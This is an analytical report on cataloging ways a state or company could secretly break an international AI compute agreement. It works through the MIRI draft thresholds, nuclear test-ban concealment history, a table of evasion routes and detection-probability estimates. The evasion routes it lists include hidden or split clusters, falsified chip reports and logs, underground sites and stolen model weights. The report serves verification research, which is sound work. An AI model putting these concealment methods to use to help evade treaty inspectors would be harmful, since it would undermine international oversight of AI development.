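# Cataloging the ways a state could cheat on an international AI agreement

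## What is a cheater-centered assessment of an AI agreement?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to limiting how they build or use AI systems. These limits give a state little security unless it can tell whether the other parties comply. The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance. Most research on AI agreements concerns the methods a verifier could use.

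In a cheater-centered assessment, the analyst supposes that some party intends to break the agreement and works out which plans would give that party what it wants. Each plan is an evasion route, a distinct way to do what the agreement forbids while appearing to comply. The analyst compiles a catalog with one entry per route. Each entry lists the route's steps, what it requires, its estimated cost and the traces it leaves. It also gives the route's detectability (the chance that someone notices and correctly identifies it within a stated time), its payoff (the AI capability, or the time, that a cheater gains over what compliance would have allowed) and the analyst's confidence in each estimate.

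The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* starts from the inspector's tools: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to how a developer has used it, and protection for whistleblowers. It mentions in one sentence that developers can get around checks on the location or shipment of hardware by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction, and treats this as a weakness of one tool. A cheater-centered catalog gives it a separate entry, in which the analyst asks who would rent, how much computing power they could get, what contracts and payments they would leave behind, and whether the gain would justify the risk. Some plans largely avoid the inspector's tools. For example, a state that steals a finished model doesn't need the training run that inspectors are looking for.

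### Basic terms

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, usually by adjusting them over very large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model. Both require computing power, or compute, and nearly all proposals for AI agreements center on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for this focus. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, which fills large buildings that outsiders can detect. Inspectors can measure compute and governments can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

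The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Analysts measure speed in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is an amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100, a data center chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

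A declaration is a party's report to the verifier of what hardware it has and where. Hardware in the report is declared compute, and any hardware the party leaves out is undeclared compute. A state can look for undeclared compute using its national technical means, which are its own ways of observing another state from outside, such as satellites, thermal imaging and signals intelligence. The term "national technical means" comes from Cold War nuclear arms control treaties, several of which barred each side from interfering with the other's observation.

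### Three kinds of agreement

The simplest agreement to which the method could apply is a cap on training compute, under which no one may train a model with more than a fixed number of FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed one in 2023, in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A cheater would have to exceed the cap without anyone noticing. But a party could also defeat the cap's purpose without violating it, by improving its algorithms to get a better model from the same compute.

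A halt on more capable AI is meant to close this gap. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, combine a compute cap with a ban on research that would make training more efficient. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, so a cap alone would steadily weaken. The ban considerably widens the list of violations, since a few researchers with a modest number of chips can break it.

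Rules for declared data centers are narrower. They might require that certain facilities run only approved work, or that developers test a model for safety before deploying it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors could verify such rules within a few years, given a serious effort. A cheater would probably try to disguise forbidden work inside a declared facility or move it somewhere else.

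The catalog of ways to cheat depends on the text of the agreement. Suppose a state secretly keeps 1,000 chips and uses them only to run an old model. An agreement that only caps training would allow this. The MIRI draft forbids the hidden cluster regardless of how the chips are used. Under rules for declared data centers, it is a violation only if the state was required to declare the site.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

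The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most useful concrete case because it contains numbers. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report the plan in advance, open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

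A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. No treaty could recall them, so the limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

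The draft requires any cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together over a network. Each party would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

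Scher and colleagues set the prohibition threshold low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much compute to train. A state that secretly trained a model with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, using 2025 methods, would break the agreement but gain very little, because better models would still be available to everyone. To gain much from scale alone, it would have to far exceed the limit. The example below therefore uses a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

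### From chips to training compute

Analysts often need to work out how long a training run would take on a given number of chips. They divide the size of the run, in operations, by the speed of the cluster. The cluster's speed is the number of H100e multiplied by 990 trillion operations per second and by utilization, which is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips reach. Utilization is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

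For 100,000 H100e at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 40% utilization rate is an assumption, and halving it to 20% would double the time for the same run to about 58 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week, which implies that the chips work at nearly full speed. At 40%, that run would take 18 days. The table applies the same 40% to other cluster sizes.

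| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The top row shows why the limit is 16 H100e. An owner of the largest permitted undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. The danger is that someone might combine many small clusters, which the draft forbids separately.

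In the bottom row, a declared data center with 100,000 H100e could reach the prohibited level in seven hours. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours, so a violation could be complete before they arrived. Occasional visits would not be enough for large sites, and the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

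A developer could try to shrink its total on paper by using less precise numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit, which chips handle faster. The draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so using lower precision does not reduce the count.

### Who the cheater could be

Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries outside it, and secret projects that a member state backs. A company could also hide a project from its own government. The main difference from a state-backed project is that the government could then help the verifier.

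A government that cheats controls much of the evidence. It can classify a site, supply a cover story, draw on military budgets and punish employees who talk. Its customs records and electricity data are of limited use to the verifier because the government provides them itself. That leaves the verifier with inspections, national technical means and people willing to risk informing.

A company that cheats is in nearly the opposite position from a state that cheats. The draft obliges each party to prevent violations by anyone in its jurisdiction, and a government that takes this seriously has powers that no foreign inspector has. It can make owners report their clusters, go through chip distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers and open a criminal investigation. The company also has less money than a state and fewer places to hide. An intermediate case arises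 when officials suspect a violation and choose not to investigate. The company then has some of the protection of a state project, and the government can deny that it knew.

A state or group outside the agreement cannot cheat in the strict sense, because it has made no promise, files no declarations and has no inspectors to deceive. It would struggle to get hardware, since the members of MIRI's draft agreement would refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. It still belongs in the catalog because it may buy chips diverted from a member state, and a member that wants to cheat may use its territory. It also has a reason for secrecy, since the draft allows members to respond with sanctions and, if those fail, to disrupt its AI project.

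A party could also openly break the agreement or leave it. A catalog of evasion routes does not cover these cases, because they call for enforcement rather than detection.

### Whether such an agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps training compute, halts the development of more capable AI or opens data centers to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their draft agreement did not exist, and diplomacy in 2026 has produced much weaker commitments.

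At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also said that they would work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026), but he warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation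 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). None of these reports mentions an agreement to limit training or the number of chips.

Only one AI treaty is called legally binding by its sponsors, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2026). It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, and the Council announced that the European Union ratified it in May. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit training compute. So far, people have only called for stronger measures. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asked for an outright ban.

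Nobody has yet cheated on an agreement of this kind, so analysts have to reason from related cases. The closest is the US system of export controls on AI chips. The controls are one country's restrictions, not a treaty, but they give buyers similar reasons to evade. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

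### The literature since 2023

Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty in 2023. In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and Scher and Thiergart published a report on verification mechanisms. Verification reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues came out in 2025, as did the MIRI draft. *AI 2040: Plan A* had appeared by 2026.

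## How can the routes be listed without leaving gaps?

A catalog fails if it omits the route a cheater would take. Analysts of nuclear arms control have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and two of their approaches also suit AI agreements. Analysts studying a nuclear test ban took a proposed method of cheating and listed everything the evader would have to get right. Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, start from the weapon and draw every technically plausible path to it.

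### What a secret nuclear test would require

In the late 1950s the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Other states detect an underground explosion mainly by its seismic waves, so a cheater would want to weaken those waves. In March 1959 a panel of US government advisers reviewed several ways to conceal a test. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reports that the panel considered the most promising method to be designing the underground chamber so that distant stations would record a smaller signal.

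The same year, Albert Latter and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the theory of cavity decoupling in *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. If a bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, most of its energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the surrounding rock springs back instead of melting or deforming. They predicted that a cavity in salt would shrink the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. Construction engineers thought it was feasible to dig cavities for explosions as large as 100 kilotons.

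Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, then reported the first experiments, the Cowboy series. The experimenters fired conventional charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in two salt cavities. A charge packed tightly in salt produced a signal about 120 times stronger than the same charge in a cavity. Latter kept the figure of 300 for comparisons with the volcanic rock of the Nevada test site. Decoupling still worked in a cavity that was too small, contrary to a guess that it would fail completely. When the pressure was 15 times too high for the cavity, the effect weakened only by a factor of four. Latter concluded that existing cavities could hide a 20-kiloton test from the monitoring network then being discussed in Geneva.

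Pierce Corden recounts that the scenario became a concern in the negotiations. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations and on-site inspections in the Soviet Union. The talks failed, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

Later measurements were less favorable to the evader. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) compared predictions with measurements for two tests. For Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton American explosion in 1966, physicists had predicted a reduction by a factor of about 125 but measured 72. For an 8-to-10-kiloton Soviet test at Azgir in 1976, computer models adjusted to fit Sterling predicted a factor of 50 to 65, but distant stations measured 12 to 15.

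The council's analysts also considered much more than the size of the signal. They listed nine groups of questions and wrote that a country hoping to hide a test of 1 to 5 kilotons would have to meet "all of the many criteria" on the list. The evader needs suitable geology and must dispose of brine or rubble unseen. The cavity must not collapse, and the ground above it must not move enough for radar satellites to notice. Radioactive gas must stay underground. Everyone involved must keep quiet, and the explosion must not be larger than planned. The evader must also repeat the test as often as the weapon's development requires. The council concluded that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that concerned the United States.

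Listing the conditions an evader must meet together can change an estimate of its chances considerably. Suppose an evader has a 90% chance of meeting each of nine conditions, and that success at one doesn't affect the others. The chance of meeting all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, whereas an analyst who looked only at the seismic signal would have estimated 90%. These percentages are only an illustration, and real conditions are rarely independent, since a state with a remote and well-guarded site has an advantage on several of them at once.

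The predecessor to the council's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), judged each scenario by whether it could practically evade all the monitoring methods together and whether it would help to develop a weapon. Many secret activities could escape detection but would not help to develop a weapon. The report found that an evader could not be confident of hiding a test above 1 or 2 kilotons, a tenth or less of what Latter had thought possible.

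### Drawing every path to the weapon

A list of conditions helps only with methods that someone has already thought of. To find the methods, the IAEA uses acquisition path analysis. For each state, analysts start with the material needed for a weapon and work backward to the ways the state could get it. The state could divert material it has declared, misuse a declared facility, build an undeclared one, import what it lacks, or combine these. The analysts judge which steps are within the state's technical ability and how long each path would take, then use the results to decide where inspectors should concentrate. They do not consider whether the state wants a weapon.

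The two approaches complement each other. A cheater must complete every step of a route but needs only one route to succeed, so each added step makes that route harder, while each added route makes the verifier's work harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rational cheater picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch cheating on two routes 90% of the time and on a third 30% of the time, the system's chance is about 30%. An analyst who left out the third route would estimate it at 90%.

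### How AI researchers have divided the problem

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct list of ways to cheat. It describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, with one or more evasion techniques for each. A state could evade satellite and thermal imaging by putting a data center underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. It could avoid detection through customs data by making its own chips or using older ones. Small teams and strict secrecy reduce the risk from whistleblowers, and shell companies hide purchases from banks. A state could also avoid inspections of AI developers by moving the work to an organization that isn't registered as one.

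Each of these techniques defeats one detection method, but a state has to defeat all of them to cheat unnoticed. For example, a state that makes its own chips leaves no customs record, but it needs a chip factory that satellites and inspectors might find. Wasil and colleagues partly address this in a separate table that matches each method's weaknesses with other methods that could compensate. They describe their list as unsystematic and propose that a "red team" invent ways to hide a project, a "blue team" look for ways to catch it, and the red team then try again.

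Baker and colleagues divide the problem by what the cheater has told the verifier. Their starting point is the IAEA's distinction between checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. They arrive at four tasks for the verifier:

- check that declared computing jobs really took place as described;
- check that those jobs follow the rules, since a party might honestly declare forbidden work and hope that nobody notices;
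- check that declared clusters do no undeclared work;
- check that there are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centers or elsewhere.

This division is meant to make compliance follow by logic. Any large-scale use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared. If it is declared, the declaration is true or false, and the work is permitted or forbidden. If it is undeclared, it runs on hardware that the verifier knows about or on hardware that it doesn't. These cases cover every possibility, so a verifier who completed all four tasks perfectly would have ruled out every large-scale violation.

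Baker and colleagues point out a weakness in their proof: a cheater could commit several kinds of violation, each below the verifier's detection threshold, that add up to a large one. They suggest halving the threshold each time the problem is divided. Two divisions produce four tasks, so each task would use a quarter of the overall threshold, and four violations just below that level would still total less than the overall threshold. The verifier would then have to detect much smaller violations, which are harder to tell from measurement error.

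For undeclared clusters, analysts also have to decide what the verifier should count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, but a state could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centers worldwide already have capacity above 10 megawatts. More than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so searching by building would involve many irrelevant facilities, some of them secret.

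A catalog should list the ways of obtaining chips before the ways of hiding a building, because every hidden cluster needs chips from somewhere. Verifiers still need to search for sites, since a verifier who starts late may never account for chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and searching for sites.

Analysts also need to decide how capable a cheater to assume. Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions:

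- developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve;
- intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work;
- future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

The first two assumptions keep small sites and small amounts of compute in the catalog. The other two add military and intelligence sites, where a state has a plausible reason to refuse entry. Assumptions like these are useful for deciding which routes to include but not for ranking them, because nearly every route looks feasible if the analyst always assumes the worst. Test-ban negotiators had this problem. According to the National Research Council, people cited decoupling for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban, although the data on it came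 from very few nuclear explosions.

### A tree of routes

These frameworks can be combined into a single tree. The top of the tree is the capability that the agreement forbids. A cheater can reach it by training a new model, improving an existing one, or running an existing model in a forbidden way. Each route requires different inputs. Training a new model takes chips, a site with power, algorithms, data and people at the same time. Improving a model takes its weights (the file of parameters that training produced) and usually much less of everything else. Running one takes weights, chips, power and a few staff. The level below lists ways to obtain and conceal each input.

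Baker and colleagues compare six inputs to AI: compute, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and water. They build verification around compute because it is both specialized and bulky. The verifier will therefore see less of the other inputs, which is a reason to examine them closely in a catalog. Existing model weights are not among the six and need a separate branch.

| Input | Ways to obtain it | Ways to conceal it |
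|---|---|---|
| Chips | Divert them from recorded buyers; omit them from the first declaration; make them secretly; rent them abroad; use declared chips for undeclared work; pool older or consumer chips | Falsify inventories or logs; report a false location; disguise the job as permitted work |
| Sites and power | Build a new site; convert an ordinary data center; use a military site; use another state's territory | Build underground; divide the hardware among small sites; locate beside a power plant |
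| Algorithms | Do forbidden research; use published work; steal a rival's methods | Present the research as permitted work; keep the team small |
| Data | Collect or buy it; generate it with a stronger model | Mix it with data for permitted projects |
| People | Reassign staff; recruit abroad | Classify the project; employ them outside registered AI developers |
| Existing model weights | Keep a model from before the agreement; download one; steal one; receive one from another state | Store a copy on ordinary equipment; run it on few chips |

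The tree lists ways to obtain each input instead of complete plans, which keeps the number of entries manageable. If there are three ways to obtain each of five inputs, the analyst has 15 entries to write, but a cheater can combine them into 3⁵, or 243, complete plans. That is too many to describe usefully, so the analyst writes up the 15 entries and then studies the few combinations that a capable cheater would prefer. A route that supplies several inputs together gets one entry, with references from the other branches. Renting computing power abroad, for example, provides chips, a building and electricity.

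The tree also has to match the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider agreements under which one state gives another chips or technical knowledge, and the main danger is that the recipient misuses them. Such an agreement gives a cheater another way to obtain inputs, which a ban on large training runs would not.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry should name the rule the route breaks and the kind of cheater it suits, followed by the seven fields from steps to confidence. The table uses a decoupled nuclear test as its example because the evidence about it is much better than for any AI route. The fields are filled in with findings from the two American reports.

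| Field | What the analyst records | Example: a 5-kiloton test in a salt cavity |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Everything the cheater must do, in order | Choose a salt dome; dissolve a cavity; pump out the brine; fire the device and record the results; clean up before inspectors arrive |
| Needs | Materials, skills and outside help | A cavity about 73 meters across at a depth of 900 meters; about seven volumes of fresh water for each volume of salt |
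| Cost | Money, time and lost efficiency | A large construction project, though much cheaper than a cavity in hard rock |
| Traces | What each step leaves behind, and who could see it | Brine, pumps and tanks; ground movement; radioactive gas; a weak seismic signal |
| Detectability | A probability and the period it covers | Probably high: with a 70-fold reduction the signal resembles that of an ordinary 70-ton explosion, and at one Russian test site the monitoring network can detect 15 tons |
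| Payoff | The gain in capability or time | Little for Russia or China; less experienced states could not master weapons beyond those they could build without testing |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is for each estimate | Low for the 70-fold reduction, which rests on one test of 0.38 kilotons |

The entry for detectability covers several stages that analysts should consider separately. The National Academy of Sciences divides seismic monitoring into detecting signals, grouping those from the same event, locating the event, identifying it and attributing it to a state. A route can defeat any one of these stages. At the prototype data center for the test ban, 40% or more of a day's detections never became part of an identified event, mostly because the events were too small for three stations to record. Attribution can fail even when the other stages succeed. If one country tests its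 bomb on another's territory, the physical evidence points to the host. A verifier who found a forbidden training run in a rented data center would have the same difficulty.

The AI entries will be weaker in several fields, especially cost and payoff, and some will contain little more than a range and a reason for it. An analyst should still keep a field that has to be left empty, so that readers can see nobody has made an estimate. If the field were missing, they might think the question doesn't matter.

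### Checking for missing routes

One way to check for gaps is to confirm that the branches cover every possibility at each point where the tree divides. The easiest way to ensure this is to split cases by whether they meet a condition, as Baker and colleagues do with declared and undeclared use. The row for chips passes if an analyst can place every chip in the world in one of its categories. Every chip is either on the verifier's register or not, and every registered chip is either being used as declared or not. The rows for algorithms and people don't divide so neatly, so an analyst should expect to have missed something there.

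Comparing two trees can reveal routes that one of them misses. Suppose one analyst organizes the routes by verification method, as Wasil and colleagues do, and another organizes them by input. The list of methods has no obvious place for a state that steals a finished model, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or makes an algorithmic advance with a few chips. None of these need involve a large data center or a large training run, the two violations that the ten methods are meant to detect. The analyst who starts from inputs finds these routes quickly by asking where else a state could get weights, data or algorithms.

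An analyst who starts from inputs tends to miss different routes, such as altering a chip's built-in software so that it sends false reports or tampering with a data center's logs, because these give the cheater no new input. They are attacks on the verifier's instruments, and an analyst thinks of them by going through the instruments one at a time. The table of routes includes them under concealment only because Wasil and colleagues had listed them by method. A careful analyst would build both trees and investigate every route that appears in only one.

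An analyst can also look at what earlier studies excluded and make each exclusion a branch of the tree. The National Research Council says in a footnote that acquiring weapons information through espionage or transfer is beyond its report's scope. That was reasonable in a study of nuclear testing, but a state that wants a weapon might do better to steal test data than to test in secret. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Wasil and colleagues leave the forbidden use of finished models to later research.

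Definitions can also create gaps. The test-ban treaty contains no technical definition of a nuclear explosion, and the National Research Council reports a dispute over whether Russia considers some very low-yield tests to be allowed. A state that reads the rule differently may do what others consider forbidden without believing it is cheating. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with AI chips. They adopt the definition in US export controls, which officials had already revised because the first version was hard to apply. If developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming chips, much of the relevant hardware would be outside that definition.

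### Wrong assumptions about the rival

The remaining gaps come from the analyst's assumptions about the cheater. Baker and colleagues assume a cheater who minimizes the chance of being caught, though they note that high costs could push a cheater toward a riskier route. A leader who expects a war or a rival's breakthrough within a year might choose the fastest route and accept a high chance of discovery. A catalog that ranks routes only by how hard they are to detect would put that route near the bottom.

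Test-ban analysts assumed an evader who wanted a high probability of never being detected, so their list of conditions is long. A state that cheats on an AI agreement may need secrecy for a much shorter time. A cluster of 100,000 H100e can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, and the state keeps the model even if inspectors discover the run the month after. It could ignore any trace that takes more than a month to interpret. An analyst who copied the nuclear conditions unchanged would reject routes that are practical for AI.

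Analysts can also look in the wrong place. The National Academy of Sciences recounts that in 1977 the Soviet Union alerted the United States to apparent South African preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence had missed them, perhaps partly because national technical means had often concentrated on active test sites. The academy also describes 26 Soviet nuclear explosions in Kazakhstan, most of them smaller than one kiloton, that Western seismologists identified only after the Soviet Union broke up and recordings from nearby stations became available. Underground tests were legal at the time, so these explosions aren't examples of successful cheating, but they show that a state can miss small events even at a site it is watching closely.

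Latter made the opposite error, crediting the evader with more than later evidence supported. Underestimating a rival leaves routes out, while overestimating one may persuade a government that no agreement is worth signing. Writing the assumption into the entry, for example that the cheater controls its own customs service or needs only a month of secrecy, lets a reader who disagrees see which estimates would change.

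### The closest thing to a full catalog

Of these studies, the one by Baker and colleagues comes closest to a full catalog, and it is the only one with a logical argument that its division of the problem is complete. They examined more than 20 verification mechanisms, considered how a cheater might get around each, and revised it in response. They also checked their findings in interviews with 18 experts. Wasil and colleagues list evasion techniques more openly, but they describe most of them in only a few words, without estimating what the technique would cost or how well it would work.

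Baker and colleagues assess how likely each mechanism is to detect a determined government, how often it would raise false alarms and what it would cost the verifier. They don't estimate the things a cheater would most want to know, such as the budget each route would need, how long it would take and what capability it would yield. Their completeness argument covers only large-scale use of AI chips, so it leaves out a stolen model running on a few hundred chips. An analyst could take the branches for declared and undeclared compute almost directly from their work, but would have to write the entries for algorithms, data, people and model weights largely from other sources.

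## How are cost, detectability and payoff estimated?

A catalog needs common units to compare different ways of cheating. It also needs numbers for things that nobody has yet done, so most estimates rely much more on assumption than on measurement.

### Units

Money is the simplest part of the cost. The other parts are delay (the months that secrecy adds to the project), lost efficiency (the extra compute the project needs because it has to work in an awkward way) and the number of people who must keep the secret. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives figures for the last two. In its scenario, an evader splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among sites of 16 H100 chips, with each site behind the electricity meter of a larger business. With no limit on memory, the evader needs 131 sites to finish in two years. If every site stays within the memory limit in the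 MIRI draft, the evader needs 298, which more than doubles the hardware.

Each site also needs a willing host and a visit from a technician about once a year. Electricians, internet providers and building staff may notice the equipment too. If 130 people know the secret and each independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An analyst who includes this risk in detectability shouldn't count it again under cost.

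An estimate of detectability means little without the period it covers. A 50% chance of detection in a year is only about 6% in a month, roughly the time a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Detectability also depends on the stage of the project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would be difficult to hide during construction but hard to find once it was running. Sites underground or in ordinary industrial buildings are easier to build unnoticed but may be easier to find later.

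Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, ties the period to what the other party can do about a violation. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to matter. If monitoring of a cheater produces m findings per month on average, the chance of at least one within the window is

1 − e^(−mw)

At 0.032 findings per month, the chance of at least one finding in a 12-month window is about 32%. The average wait for a finding would be 31 months.

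Payoff is either extra capability, which analysts often approximate by extra training compute, or months gained over compliance. To convert one into the other, suppose the cheater uses k times as much compute as the rules allow, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. Then

months gained = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

With g = 3, the current rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold excess is worth about 25 months. An agreement that restricts research would lower g. For an agreement like the MIRI draft, Parshall uses an estimate of 1.5, which makes the same excess worth 68 months. The more an agreement slows everyone else, the more time a violator gains. The formula treats compute and better algorithms as interchangeable, which is only roughly true.

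### Where the numbers come from

Engineering calculations are the best source when a route has a physical footprint. Parshall starts from measurements of H100 servers, which draw about 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds 30% to 110%. With a middle value of 60%, a 16-chip site draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes.

About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a load of that size. If 130 of them contain secret chips, a random inspection has a chance of about 1 in 1,800 of finding some. The number of inspections, n, that gives a 95% chance of at least one find satisfies

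(1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ = 0.05

Inspectors would need to carry out about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year for two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out around 30,000 a year. The same arithmetic works for chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) supposes that 2.5 billion usable chips exist and that a violation uses 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching it. If the violation used only 10,000 chips, they would have to examine 580,000, because each examination would be less likely to find a misused chip.

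Such calculations are weakest where they depend on people or on untested assumptions. Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. If inspectors missed them half the time, they would need twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that power monitoring would expose any hidden load above a fifth of the host's own, but in Parshall's test on real meter records, a simple screen missed 17% to 26% of such loads. Allowing for these misses raised the number of inspections required by a factor of 1.9. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that their estimate of the smallest data center that satellites can reliably spot rests on a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

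Records of past evasion show what people did under real pressure, but they omit everyone who stayed hidden. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four secret nuclear programs that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They exclude the Iraqi and North Korean programs, which began before 1991, leaving two cases in 34 years, or 0.06 per year. They use this figure to support an assumed rate of 0.05 attempts per year. But the 0.06 figure counts only discovered programs, so if monitors find only half of all attempts, the true rate is twice as high. Records of chip smuggling are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) could document fewer than half of the chips in its median estimate of the total.

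When neither physics nor history can supply an estimate, analysts ask experts or use their own judgment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 verification mechanisms by priority, using what it calls "an informal assessment" of their costs and benefits. The order is useful for deciding what to study first, but it doesn't show how much better the first mechanism is than the second. If experts gave numbers, readers could at least see where they disagree, especially if each expert wrote one down before hearing the others. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have all read the same few reports. For some quantities, experts have no evidence to consult. Gan states that this is true of the model's values for what survival and strategic control are worth to a country.

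### A small simulation

Most estimates of a route depend on several uncertain inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is. The following example uses invented input ranges to estimate how much training a secret project could complete before discovery.

1. Draw the number of chips: median 20,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 5,000 to 80,000.
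2. Draw the utilization: median 30%, with a 90% range of 20% to 45%.
3. Draw the operating time before discovery: median 12 months, with a 90% range of 4 to 36.
4. Multiply the chips by 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second, the utilization and the operating time in seconds.
5. Save the result, repeat 10,000 times and sort the results from lowest to highest.

If each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which half the median is as likely as twice the median, the median result is about 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP. Ninety percent of results fall between 3×10²⁵ and 1.2×10²⁷, and about 72% exceed 10²⁶. Multiplying the three low values, and then the three high values, gives a range of 10²⁵ to 3.4×10²⁷, which is too wide because the three inputs will rarely all be at the same extreme.

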